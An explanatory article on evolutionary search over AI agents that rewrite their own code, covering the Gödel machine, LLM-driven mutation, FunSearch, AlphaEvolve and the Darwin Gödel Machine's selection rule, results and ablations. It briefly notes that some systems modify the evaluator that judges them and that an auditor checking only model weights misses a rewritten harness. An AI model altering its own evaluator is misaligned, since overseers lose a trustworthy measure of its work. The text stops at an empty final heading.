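# Evolutionary search over self-modifying AI code: how it works, what it costs and how it compares with human evolution

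## What is evolutionary search over AI code?

Evolutionary search over AI code is a way to improve an AI system through trial and error. A controlling program copies the system's source code, changes the copies, tests each one, and makes the next round of copies from those that did well. Programmers have used this method to evolve simple programs since the 1980s. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to coding agents that edit their own source code.

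An agent here is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a file editor or a command line, until it finishes a task. The language model, also called a foundation model, is a large neural network that a company has already trained on vast amounts of text and code. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. The model is "frozen" if its weights don't change during the search. The harness, sometimes called the scaffold, is everything around the model: the prompts that tell it what to do, the tools, the memory, and the code that decides what happens next.

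### One round of the loop

Suppose an agent that repairs software fixes four bugs out of a set of ten. The controlling program makes three copies of the agent's code, and each copy gets one change. Copy A gets a tool that finds every place in a project where a given function appears. Copy B gets an extra line in its prompt telling the model to run the project's tests before it submits a repair. Copy C gets a rewritten file editor that contains a typo. All three then try to fix the same ten bugs. A fixes five, B fixes six, and C crashes when it opens its first file.

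The controlling program discards C, keeps A and B, and makes most of the next copies from B. One of those copies happens to get a search tool like A's and fixes seven. After dozens of rounds, the best copy may look little like the agent that started the search.

The vocabulary comes from biology. A mutation is any change to a copy's code, whether a random process or a language model wrote it. A copy's fitness is its score, which determines how likely it is to become a parent. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, in this case the ten bugs and their tests. Many searches also store earlier versions in an archive, so A can still become a parent in round nine if B's descendants have stopped improving.

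In a self-modifying system, the agent writes the mutations itself. A harness is a folder of files, so an agent that can edit other people's code can also edit its own harness, given an instruction such as "add a search tool".

But B's lead over A may be luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same copy can score differently on two runs. An agent with a 50% chance of fixing each bug will fix six or more out of ten in about 38% of runs. A larger set of bugs would compare A and B more reliably but cost more to run.

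### What the search can change

The same loop can work on very different kinds of code, and much confusion about "self-improving AI" comes from treating them as the same.

Sometimes the code is an outside program that the AI works on. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes algorithms for a problem in mathematics or computing, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as material for further attempts. This produces a better algorithm, but the system doesn't get better at finding the next one unless somebody uses the algorithm in building AI.

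In other systems the code is the agent's own harness, as in the bug-fixing example. The best-known of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses coding agents with frozen models.

The search could also change the scripts, data and settings used to train the model. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because each such mutation would require training a foundation model.

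Most published systems that rewrite their own code change the harness and leave the model alone, partly because a harness is readable text and a bad edit is easy to undo. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes changes to the harness as typically faster and more reversible than changes to the model, which are slower but more stable. The harness also greatly affects the result. On one set of software-repair tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% inside an early harness and 28.3% inside a later one (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

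There are exceptions. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that trains the weights after changes to the harness are finished. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights without training and tests each edit. Some systems modify the search itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of 114 studies, lists the procedure that proposes changes and even the evaluator that judges them among the things such systems modify.

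Whether "most" is accurate also depends on what counts as self-improvement. If it includes models that train on data they have generated, work that changes a model's weights is common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) places 340 of the 1,250 papers it surveys in that category, but few of the systems in those papers rewrite code.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) groups FunSearch with the Darwin Gödel Machine because the model stays fixed in both. It warns that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss a rewritten harness.

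### From proof to testing

The idea of machines designing better machines is much older than any program that could do it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, but he gave no algorithm and declined to guess what principles the machines would use.

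The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), treats every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and relies on evolutionary pressure to select useful strategies. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes how one part of the thesis applied genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming breeds programs by variation and selection, and applying it to itself was meant to evolve better ways of breeding them as well. Schmidhuber conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that his computers were clearly too weak. By 1994 he had a different method, in which a program changed itself and kept the changes only while statistics showed that rewards were coming in faster.

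That was already selection by results, and it came with no guarantee that the surviving changes were the best available. The Gödel machine was Schmidhuber's attempt to get one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts that run side by side. One part deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs. The program's code contains axioms, statements that it takes as given, about the computer it runs on, the environment, the rewards on offer and its own initial text. From these the proof searcher tries to derive a theorem of one particular form about a candidate replacement program:

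*expected reward if the machine switches now > expected reward if it leaves its program as it is*

In the standard version, expected reward means the expected sum of all rewards from the present to the end of the machine's lifetime. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which can overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of continuing to search, because a machine that leaves its program as it is may find a better rewrite later. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. This is why Schmidhuber could call each such rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the resources and the proof searcher that the machine began with.

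A Gödel machine must pass up every improvement that it cannot prove is useful. Some improvements have no such proof because the axioms are too weak. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Other improvements have proofs that the machine would not find with the time and memory it has. Another objection is based on Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide a nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replied that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime, and that some useful proofs are easy. For example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is plainly worth the moment it takes to install.

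That reply seems right as far as it goes, but people who build agents mostly care about changes other than faster subroutines. They want to know, for example, whether a code-search tool will help. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the effect depends heavily on the model's training and on the task, and a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Proving the gain in advance would require axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights will react to an unfamiliar tool, on bugs that nobody has reported yet, and no one has such axioms.

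So the builders of these systems kept the self-rewriting but dropped the requirement to prove that a change helps. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a working Gödel machine as out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived. These agents made a relaxed version possible, in which the system changes its code, runs the new copy on a benchmark and looks at the score. Zhang and colleagues compare this with biological evolution, in which nothing verifies a mutation before an organism has to live with it. A benchmark score gives less assurance than a proof, which covers every situation that the axioms describe. The score covers only the tasks in the test, so a copy that improves on those tasks may have become worse at others.

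Testing rival programs also requires a task that can be repeated. Schmidhuber noticed that a machine with a single life and one long task cannot try them out, because the first trial would use up its life. Software repair can be repeated because the controlling program can restore a project to its original state and give it to the next copy, as often as the budget allows.

### The two benchmarks

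A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Two benchmarks appear repeatedly in research on self-modifying agents.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks checked by professional programmers. In each task, an agent must fix a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests, and OpenAI counts a repair as correct only if it passes the tests for that problem and breaks no test that passed before.

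Polyglot is a benchmark of 225 difficult exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Aider (2024), the maker of a coding tool, compiled it from the teaching site Exercism. Automatic tests mark the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the usual score allows a second attempt after the model is shown its errors, but Zhang and colleagues count only the first.

SWE-bench Verified is now much less trusted. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's reviewers had examined 138 tasks that one of its models failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model the company tested could also reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task text, for some tasks,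 which means those tasks were in its training data. These problems matter less for an evolutionary search than for a ranking of models, and the differences between copies' scores are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Copies that call the same frozen model all have the same memorized answers available, so memorization alone does not explain why one copy beats another, although a new harness might be better at retrieving those answers.

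### Three open questions

Replacing proof with testing made self-rewriting agents possible, but how much they can achieve is still unclear. When a search succeeds, the language model may simply be good at writing useful changes, selection among the copies may drive the improvement, or any method might have done as well with that many attempts. It is also unclear what limits the improvement. Possible limits include the need to test every copy, tests that reward the wrong thing, and the model inside the agent, which never changes. Human beings also came about through copying, variation and selection, but over a far longer time and without anyone writing the mutations. It remains to be seen how closely the two processes correspond and how much computation each would need.

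## Why was random mutation of code so slow, and what did language models change?

Most random changes to a program break it. The line of Python `total = price * count` has 21 characters, and there are about 2,000 ways to replace one of them with another character on the keyboard. An edit inside `count` usually produces the name of a variable that doesn't exist, so the program crashes. Replacing the equals sign with a letter makes the line invalid Python. Replacing the multiplication sign with a plus sign gives a program that runs but computes the wrong total. Hardly any of the 2,000 edits could make the program better.

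Neural networks tolerate random changes much better than code does. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) points out that a small enough change to a network's weights predictably makes a small change in its behavior, so a search can improve the network in small steps. By contrast, even the smallest edit to code may change everything the program does.

Genetic programming avoids some of the damage that random mutation does to code. It usually treats a program as a tree of expressions and swaps one valid part for another, so the new programs at least run. But a researcher often has to decide in advance which functions, variables and control structures the search may use, and this limits what can evolve. Mutating ordinary code letter by letter needs no such preparation, but *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) calls this very naive because the number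 of possible edits grows extremely fast.

### Edits that help only together

Some improvements also need several edits at once. Suppose a program has 1,000 positions, each of which can hold any of 100 symbols. A random edit picks a position and writes a symbol there, so there are 100,000 possible edits. Suppose also that two of these edits would improve the program, but only if the search finds both.

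Suppose first that each edit helps alone. Either can come first, so the search finds one after about 50,000 trials on average. It keeps that copy and needs about 100,000 more to find the other, for a total of 150,000.

Now suppose that neither edit helps without the other, as when one line has to store a value and another has to use it. The search then has to make both edits in the same trial. There are 499,500 pairs of positions and 10,000 ways to fill each pair, so it needs about 5 billion trials. Saving copies with only one edit for later doesn't help much, because the two useful ones score no better than their parent and look the same to the search as all the other copies with one harmless edit.

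The gap widens quickly as the number of edits grows:

| Edits needed | Average trials if each edit helps alone | Average trials if they help only together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 5 billion |
| 3 | 183,000 | 166 trillion |
| 5 | 228,000 | 8 × 10²² |

A computer that tests 10,000 small programs a second would run 5 billion trials in about six days, but 166 trillion would take more than 500 years. Coding agents take far longer to test. If each trial took one minute, even the 150,000 trials of the easy case would take over three months.

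Biologists describe the same problem with a fitness landscape, a map that gives every possible genotype, or here every possible program, a height equal to its fitness. Programs one edit apart are neighbors, and a peak is a program that no single edit can improve. If the effects of edits add up, there is only one peak and every order of useful edits leads to it, so five useful edits can be made in any of 120 orders. But if two edits each do harm alone and help only together, a search that accepts only improvements will reject whichever it tries first. Such pairs are necessary but not sufficient for a landscape without neutral mutations to have several peaks, according to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026).

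### Theoretical limits on evolutionary search

Several researchers have tried to work out which targets an evolutionary search can reach in a reasonable time. They mostly distinguish polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, from exponential time, which multiplies by a fixed factor with each added unit of size. For a problem of size 100, a search that takes the cube of the size needs a million generations, while one that takes 2 to the power of the size needs about 10³⁰, more than any population could live through.

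*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) models an organism that faces a number of conditions, each on or off. Every combination of conditions has an ideal response, and the organism's fitness depends on how often its response matches the ideal. Each generation can try only a limited number of variants, and which ones survive depends only on their total scores. Valiant calls a class of responses evolvable if a population can get close to the ideal from any starting point in polynomial time.

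Suppose an organism does best by acting only when conditions 1 and 4 are both on, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. An organism that responds to condition 1 alone is right 75% of the time, while one that responds to an irrelevant condition is right 50% of the time. The first organism therefore has an advantage, and a later mutation can add condition 4. Valiant proves that all rules of this kind, which require every condition in some set to be on, can evolve when combinations are equally common.

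Random mutation and selection can't find parity rules efficiently. A parity rule is true when an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset are on. An organism with the correct subset is always right, but one whose subset is wrong by even one condition is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. With 50 conditions there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, and the scores don't show which are nearly correct. Either the population or the number of generations would have to grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

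That result assumes that total scores are the only information available. Valiant notes that parity can be learned by other means. A learner that can look at individual cases gets one equation about the hidden subset from each, and with enough cases it can solve the equations by ordinary algebra to find the subset.

*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function. In the simplest version of the model, all sequences outside a target region around one ideal sequence are equally fit. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence already matches the ideal at about a quarter of its positions. Random drift rarely raises that share much. When half the positions match, for example, a random mutation is three times as likely to destroy a match as to create one. The expected time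 therefore grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, unless the target region is so wide that ordinary random sequences almost fall inside it.

This holds even for a population that starts only a few mutations away, since most such populations drift away. Running many searches in parallel from distant starting points doesn't solve the problem either. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the landscape is flat, and real evolution often has a slope to climb. But Chatterjee and colleagues also find exponential times on some landscapes with slopes.

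The proposed solution is to restart the search repeatedly from a point near the target. If gene duplication, for example, keeps producing sequences that are a small, fixed number of mutations from the target, most attempts still fail, but at least one is very likely to succeed in polynomial time. An archive gives a code search a similar advantage, because the controlling program can return to a promising version as often as needed.

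*Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) shows that a population can take exponentially long to reach a fitness peak, even when there is only one peak and a short uphill path leads to it. The population takes whichever uphill step is available, and those steps may follow a long route. In one landscape with six positions, taking the best available mutation every time leads to the peak in 14 steps, though two would have been enough. The same construction with 120 positions gives a route of more than 2 × 10¹⁸ steps.

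Evolution can be even slower on some landscapes with many peaks. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which the effect of each position depends on a few others. Some landscapes in this model have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. If certain search problems have no fast algorithm, as computer scientists generally assume, no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak on every landscape in the model. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often such landscapes occur in nature or in code. A population that can't reach a peak in any practical amount of time can still keep improving throughout that time.

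### Experiments before language models

Programmers ran into these difficulties long before anyone proved theorems about them. In 1976 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that explored mathematics by following a large body of heuristics, rules of thumb about which topics and experiments were likely to be fruitful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's eventual limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as another subject to explore, which makes it an early relative of today's self-modifying agents.

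Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including Lisp programming, three-dimensional computer chips, discovering heuristics and designing naval fleets for a game. He entered Eurisko's fleet in a national tournament in 1981 and won, but he had sifted the program's results by hand throughout and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Haase (1987) concluded from Eurisko, in *Discovery Systems*, that discovery programs need a close connection between how they represent an idea and what the idea means. This applies to all random editing of code. Short definitions in Lisp, the language AM used, have that connection for elementary mathematics, so a small change to one often produces another sensible concept, but longer programs mostly lack that connection.

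In the early 2000s the computer scientist Lee Spector tried letting programs evolve their own methods of reproduction. He designed a language called Push, in which programs could contain the code that produced their offspring, so a program could pass on its way of reproducing as well as its way of solving the problem. New code still came from random variation, though, and a program with a poor method of reproduction could ruin its descendants.

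Avida is a simulated world in which short programs also copy themselves, with random errors, and compete for computing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, gave programs extra computing time if they could perform logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, which checks whether two inputs are equal bit by bit, took 19 instructions in the shortest program the researchers knew of. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when the researchers did not reward the simpler operations.

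This is the two-edit example on a larger scale. Rewarding the simpler operations let selection preserve partial progress toward the difficult one. But Lenski and colleagues chose those rewards themselves, and someone who wants a better coding agent may not know which intermediate abilities to reward.

AutoML-Zero (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a Google system, tried to evolve machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations by testing large numbers of programs. According to a news account from SPE, an engineering society, each population began with 100 random combinations of operations and was tested on a simple task, such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of trucks. The system copied the best performers, randomly replaced, edited or deleted parts of their code, and removed the oldest programs. Thousands of populations ran at once and occasionally exchanged members.

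The system tested tens of thousands of algorithms a second. Even 10,000 a second is 864 million a day, and the system took days to rediscover techniques that researchers had developed over decades. That speed was possible only because the programs were tiny and the tasks quick. Running a coding agent on a set of software bugs takes far too long to do 10,000 times a second.

### The language model as mutation operator

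A mutation operator is whatever turns a parent's code into a child's. When a language model is the mutation operator, the controlling program sends it a prompt containing the parent's code and an instruction to improve it. The prompt usually includes the parent's score and often error messages or failed tests from the last run. The model returns either a new version of the file or a diff, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The controlling program then applies the change and tests the result.

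In the bug-fixing example from the previous section, copy C crashed because of a typo. Random mutation can't use the error message, so it would need about 100,000 attempts to put the right character in the right place in a file of 1,000 positions. A language model given the code and the error message can go straight to the misspelled word.

Lehman and colleagues tested this difference using a model with 300 million parameters, small by current standards, that was trained on changes people had made to code on GitHub. Each training example contained a file, the programmer's short description of a change, and the change itself, so the model learned to produce plausible edits that matched a description.

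The researchers put up to five bugs in a short function that checks whether an odd number of its four inputs are 1. Four bugs were misnamed variables and the fifth was a wrong number in the arithmetic. A single mutation had to make the function pass its tests. They generated the random mutations with a simple genetic-programming system, limited it to the kind of swap that these bugs required, and tuned its mutation rate by hand.

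The random operator's chance of success fell exponentially with each added bug, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. The language model could fix all five in one edit, and its success rate dropped noticeably only with the fifth bug, which was of a different type from the other four. In a second test, on a quadratic formula with plus signs changed to minus signs, the random operator did much worse with two bugs than with one, while the language model did equally well with either number.

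The language model had help that a random operator can't use. A comment in the parity function stated its purpose, and the instruction was "Fixed bugs." Both functions are also textbook exercises that the model had probably seen in correct form. So the experiment is good evidence that a language model can make several coordinated edits when the purpose of the code is clear, a task at which random mutation fails. It is weaker evidence that a language model can invent something new.

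In a larger experiment in the same work, Lehman and colleagues asked the model to change Python programs that build simulated walking robots in Sodarace, a two-dimensional world the model had not seen in training. The instructions were as vague as "Small change to make_walker function." Starting from simple handwritten designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. The model's edits usually left the program able to run, and selection found the ones that made robots walk.

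Some of the theoretical limits on random mutation don't apply to directed editing by a language model. Valiant's proof about parity assumes that only total scores guide the search, but a language model can also see the code and the individual failures, and may recognize the missing rule. Chatterjee and colleagues assume random mutations one at a time, so their waiting times don't apply either. Kaznatcheev's worst cases still apply, because they cover every efficient procedure, including one that looks ahead. A language model can help only to the extent that real programming problems are easier than those cases, and the problems people care about often seem to be easier.

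Recent searches test far fewer candidates than AutoML-Zero did. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes agents that started with a crude template for an optimizer, which is a program that looks for the best solution to a numerical problem. They rewrote it over 100 rounds, and the resulting optimizers beat the leading human-designed ones in three types of problem. The comparison is rough, since the tasks were different, the template already worked, and a call to a large language model costs vastly more than a random edit. Still, random mutation of a whole software project would have almost no chance of succeeding with only 100 candidates.

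Researchers can also train a model to control the size of each mutation. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to make changes of low, medium or high strength. Their system mutates a plain-English description of a strategy and then turns it into a program. When mutations changed behavior by a small or moderate amount, the ones made in English preserved more of the parent's fitness. This helps an evolutionary search because a child that loses most of its parent's abilities rarely has descendants.

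### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve evolve programs separate from the agent itself, and they need a problem whose answers a computer can check. One example, from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), is fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evolved program outputs the circles' centers and radii. A short program then checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii to get the score.

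FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in 2023, evolves one function inside a program that people have written. One task was to find large cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three on a line. The fixed part of the program goes through the points one by one, in an order set by the evolving function, and adds each point that doesn't complete a line. To improve the function, FunSearch gives a language model a few earlier versions, sorted by score, and asks for the next one. It then runs the new function, stores it if it works, and uses the stored functions in later prompts.

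After about a million attempts, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496. Because the result was a program, mathematicians could study how the program built the set.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) works on whole files with hundreds of lines. Stronger models propose changes as diffs, and the prompts can include results and instructions as well as earlier programs. It usually needs thousands of attempts, not millions. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. Its gain on the circle problem was much smaller, raising the sum from 2.634 to 2.63586.

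Both systems choose programs for the next prompt partly for their scores and partly for their variety. Selection influences the model through these prompts, since its weights never change. Each prompt contains better examples than the last, and the model builds on them. This may or may not achieve more than asking for the same number of fresh programs, depending on cost.

### Proposals cluster around familiar code

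The quality of a directed edit depends on the knowledge behind it. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on the circle problem with two prompts. One gave only a bare description of the problem, and the other included expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes and putting some in the corners. The system reached the best previous ShinkaEvolve result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. Three runs per prompt are very few, but the difference fits how these searches work, since the model proposes edits that its training and the prompt make likely.

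That becomes a problem if the likely proposals are always the same. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, examined this without selection, accepting every valid program. They gave a language model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked it for a mutation, fed the result back in and repeated this 300 times. They used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with random mutations that replaced one branch of the program with another.

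The random operator produced about 270 different programs per chain, with 143 different structures. A structure here means the arrangement of loops, conditions and steps, ignoring details such as whether the agent turns left or right. The typical language-model chain had about 10 structures, and 87% of these chains had fewer than 20. Most stopped producing much that was new within 50 to 100 steps, and some ended up switching back and forth between two programs.

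The wording of the instruction had a large effect that was hard to predict. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures in 300 steps, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason before answering, produced up to 225 structures, more than the random operator. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction, so the ranking is tentative, but reasoning increased the variety in both cases where they tested a model with and without it.

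These chains are also artificial. The language was tiny and unfamiliar, and a model may vary Python more freely. In a real search, selection and new test results would also keep changing what the model sees, which might stop it from repeating similar structures. Random mutation explored many more structures in this experiment, but nobody checked whether any of them were good, and variety has no value if the programs don't work. Two programs with the same structure can also behave quite differently.

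Builders of these systems have nevertheless taken precautions from the start. Lehman and colleagues combined their model with a search method that keeps the best program of each of many types, so that a single successful design can't take over. Later systems reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, or divide the population into groups that evolve separately. As a less compute-intensive precaution, Gurkan and colleagues suggest running a few chains without selection before the search begins and choosing an instruction that keeps producing new structures.

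## How does an agent breed better versions of itself?

Zhang and colleagues started the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system of self-editing coding agents, with a single agent built in Python around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept this first agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. It had one tool for running commands in a terminal and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file, so changing one line with it meant rewriting the whole file.

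The controlling program then ran for 80 iterations. In each one, it chose a parent from the archive, looked for a weakness in how the parent worked, told the parent to fix that weakness in its own code, and tested the resulting child.

### Choosing a parent

Any agent in the archive can become a parent unless it has a perfect score. The choice is random, but some agents have better odds than others. The program gives each agent a weight:

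*weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)*

The first part is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The curve reaches its midpoint at a score of 0.5, and the 10 makes it fairly steep. The second part shrinks as the agent produces more working children, meaning ones that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents.

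Suppose the archive holds only two agents. One solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.100. The other solves 30% but has no children, so its weight is 0.119 × 1, or 0.119. The weaker agent is therefore more likely to be chosen as the parent, with a chance of about 54%.

| Score | No working children | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
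| 30% | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

Among agents without children, one that solves 50% of tasks is over ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. That advantage shrinks with each working child the stronger agent produces, and once it has ten, a childless 20% agent is more likely to be chosen.

The rule counts only working children, so an agent whose children all break keeps its full weight. This gives a promising agent more chances after bad luck, but the search can waste many attempts on an agent that is bad at editing itself.

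### Writing and testing the child

Next, the program uses o1, an OpenAI model that Zhang and colleagues chose for its reasoning ability, to diagnose why the parent failed a task. The model receives the log of the task, the parent's source code, the bug report, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It returns a summary of what went wrong, a list of possible improvements, and a detailed proposal for one of them, written like a request in a project's issue tracker.

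People wrote a good deal of advice into the prompt for this step. They ask for an improvement to the agent's general coding ability, not a fix for one bug. They also warn against adding tools that work in only one project, forcing the agent to use a particular tool, and creating loops that might never end.

Each proposal is based on a single failure, which may not be typical. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier systems for this, because a fault that recurs on several tasks is more likely to lie in the agent's code. Their system can also show the model two logs from the same agent, or logs from two agents that tried the same task.

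The parent then carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code, and this copy is the child.

The program tests the child in stages. It starts with 10 tasks, mainly to find out whether the child can still edit code. If it can, it goes on to 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200. The Polyglot tests have only two stages, of 10 and 50 tasks.

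Testing in stages saves a lot of work. Only 41 of the 80 children in the SWE-bench run (51.3%) could still edit code. Giving all 80 the full 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts. The first two stages took about 2,850, and the third added 140 for each agent that reached it.

Finally, the program adds the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The program discards children that can't edit code.

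### What the search found

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model fees. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In that run, the much cheaper o3-mini did the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the edits to the agent's code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are from 2025 and used models that are now far behind, so its gains are more informative than its final scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which solved 50.8% of Polyglot in its starting harness and 93.3% after the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the same system at 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, includes several other systems above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

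The SWE-bench figures also cover only 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from three of its 12 projects: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. OpenHands, an open-source agent that people designed around the same model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. So the search started from a very basic harness and roughly matched good human work, but didn't surpass it.

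On Polyglot, the search chose agents by their scores on 50 exercises, where the best agent went from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of that gain is luck, because selection favors agents that happened to do well on those particular exercises. The other 175 exercises had almost no part in choosing the agent, so they provide a useful check on whether the gain was real. If the agent's score on the 50 held up in the full test, it must have solved about 29% of the other 175, compared with about 14% for the original agent.

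The changes behind these gains are easy to follow because the archive keeps every edit. Six of them led to the best SWE-bench agent:

- It checks its own fix and tries again if it changed nothing or changed only test files.
- It can view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
- It can replace one exact piece of text, as long as that text occurs only once in the file.
- It summarizes the earlier conversation when this grows too long for the model.
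- It writes up to three fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks the best.
- It looks at its previous attempts and their test results before it tries again.

The best Polyglot agent acquired similar features, including up to three attempts at each exercise and an editing tool with an undo command.

Experienced programmers would recognize all of these ideas. The starting code already had a prompt for running a project's tests and imported a function for breaking ties between rival fixes. The change that compares three fixes mostly connected existing parts, but the search still had to find that useful combination.

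An agent also had to get the details of a change right. Two agents in the SWE-bench run tried to make the editing tool more precise. One kept the old command for overwriting a file, added options for editing by line or by piece of text, and scored 23.3%. The other swapped the old command for the exact-replacement command and scored 40.5%. The percentages match 14 of 60 tasks and 81 of 200, so they probably come from different stages of testing, and the true gap may be smaller. Still, a search that tried each idea only once could easily have dropped this one after the weaker result.

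### Which parts of the method mattered

Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations, versions of the system with one part removed or simplified. In the first, the original agent made every edit, however good its descendants became. In the second, the best agent so far was always the parent. The third had no archive, so each edit started from the newest agent that still worked.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
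|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

With the original agent as the only editor, scores rose early in the run and then leveled off. The original agent also produced fewer working children, 26 out of 80 instead of 41. A likely reason is that it never got the better editing tools its descendants had, so it kept rewriting whole files.

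The version without an archive did worst, but it is a weak baseline. It builds on each new working agent even if that agent is much worse than the last, so a single bad edit harms every agent that follows. Its failure shows that a search needs some way to recover from bad edits, but keeping only the best agent would provide that too.

Comparing the full system with a version that always chooses the best agent is therefore the fairer test of the archive, and the full system scored about 10 points higher on SWE-bench. This is possibly because two of the winning agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a search that always picks the best would have passed over them. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, credits such lower-scoring ancestors in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* with features that later led to large gains.

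The 10-point gap is uncertain. On 200 tasks, chance alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 5 points, and two runs of the same search can also turn out differently. The gap on Polyglot is only four exercises out of 50. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there seems stable. The version that always picks the best agent would also need repeat runs to show how often it gets stuck.

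### A greedy alternative

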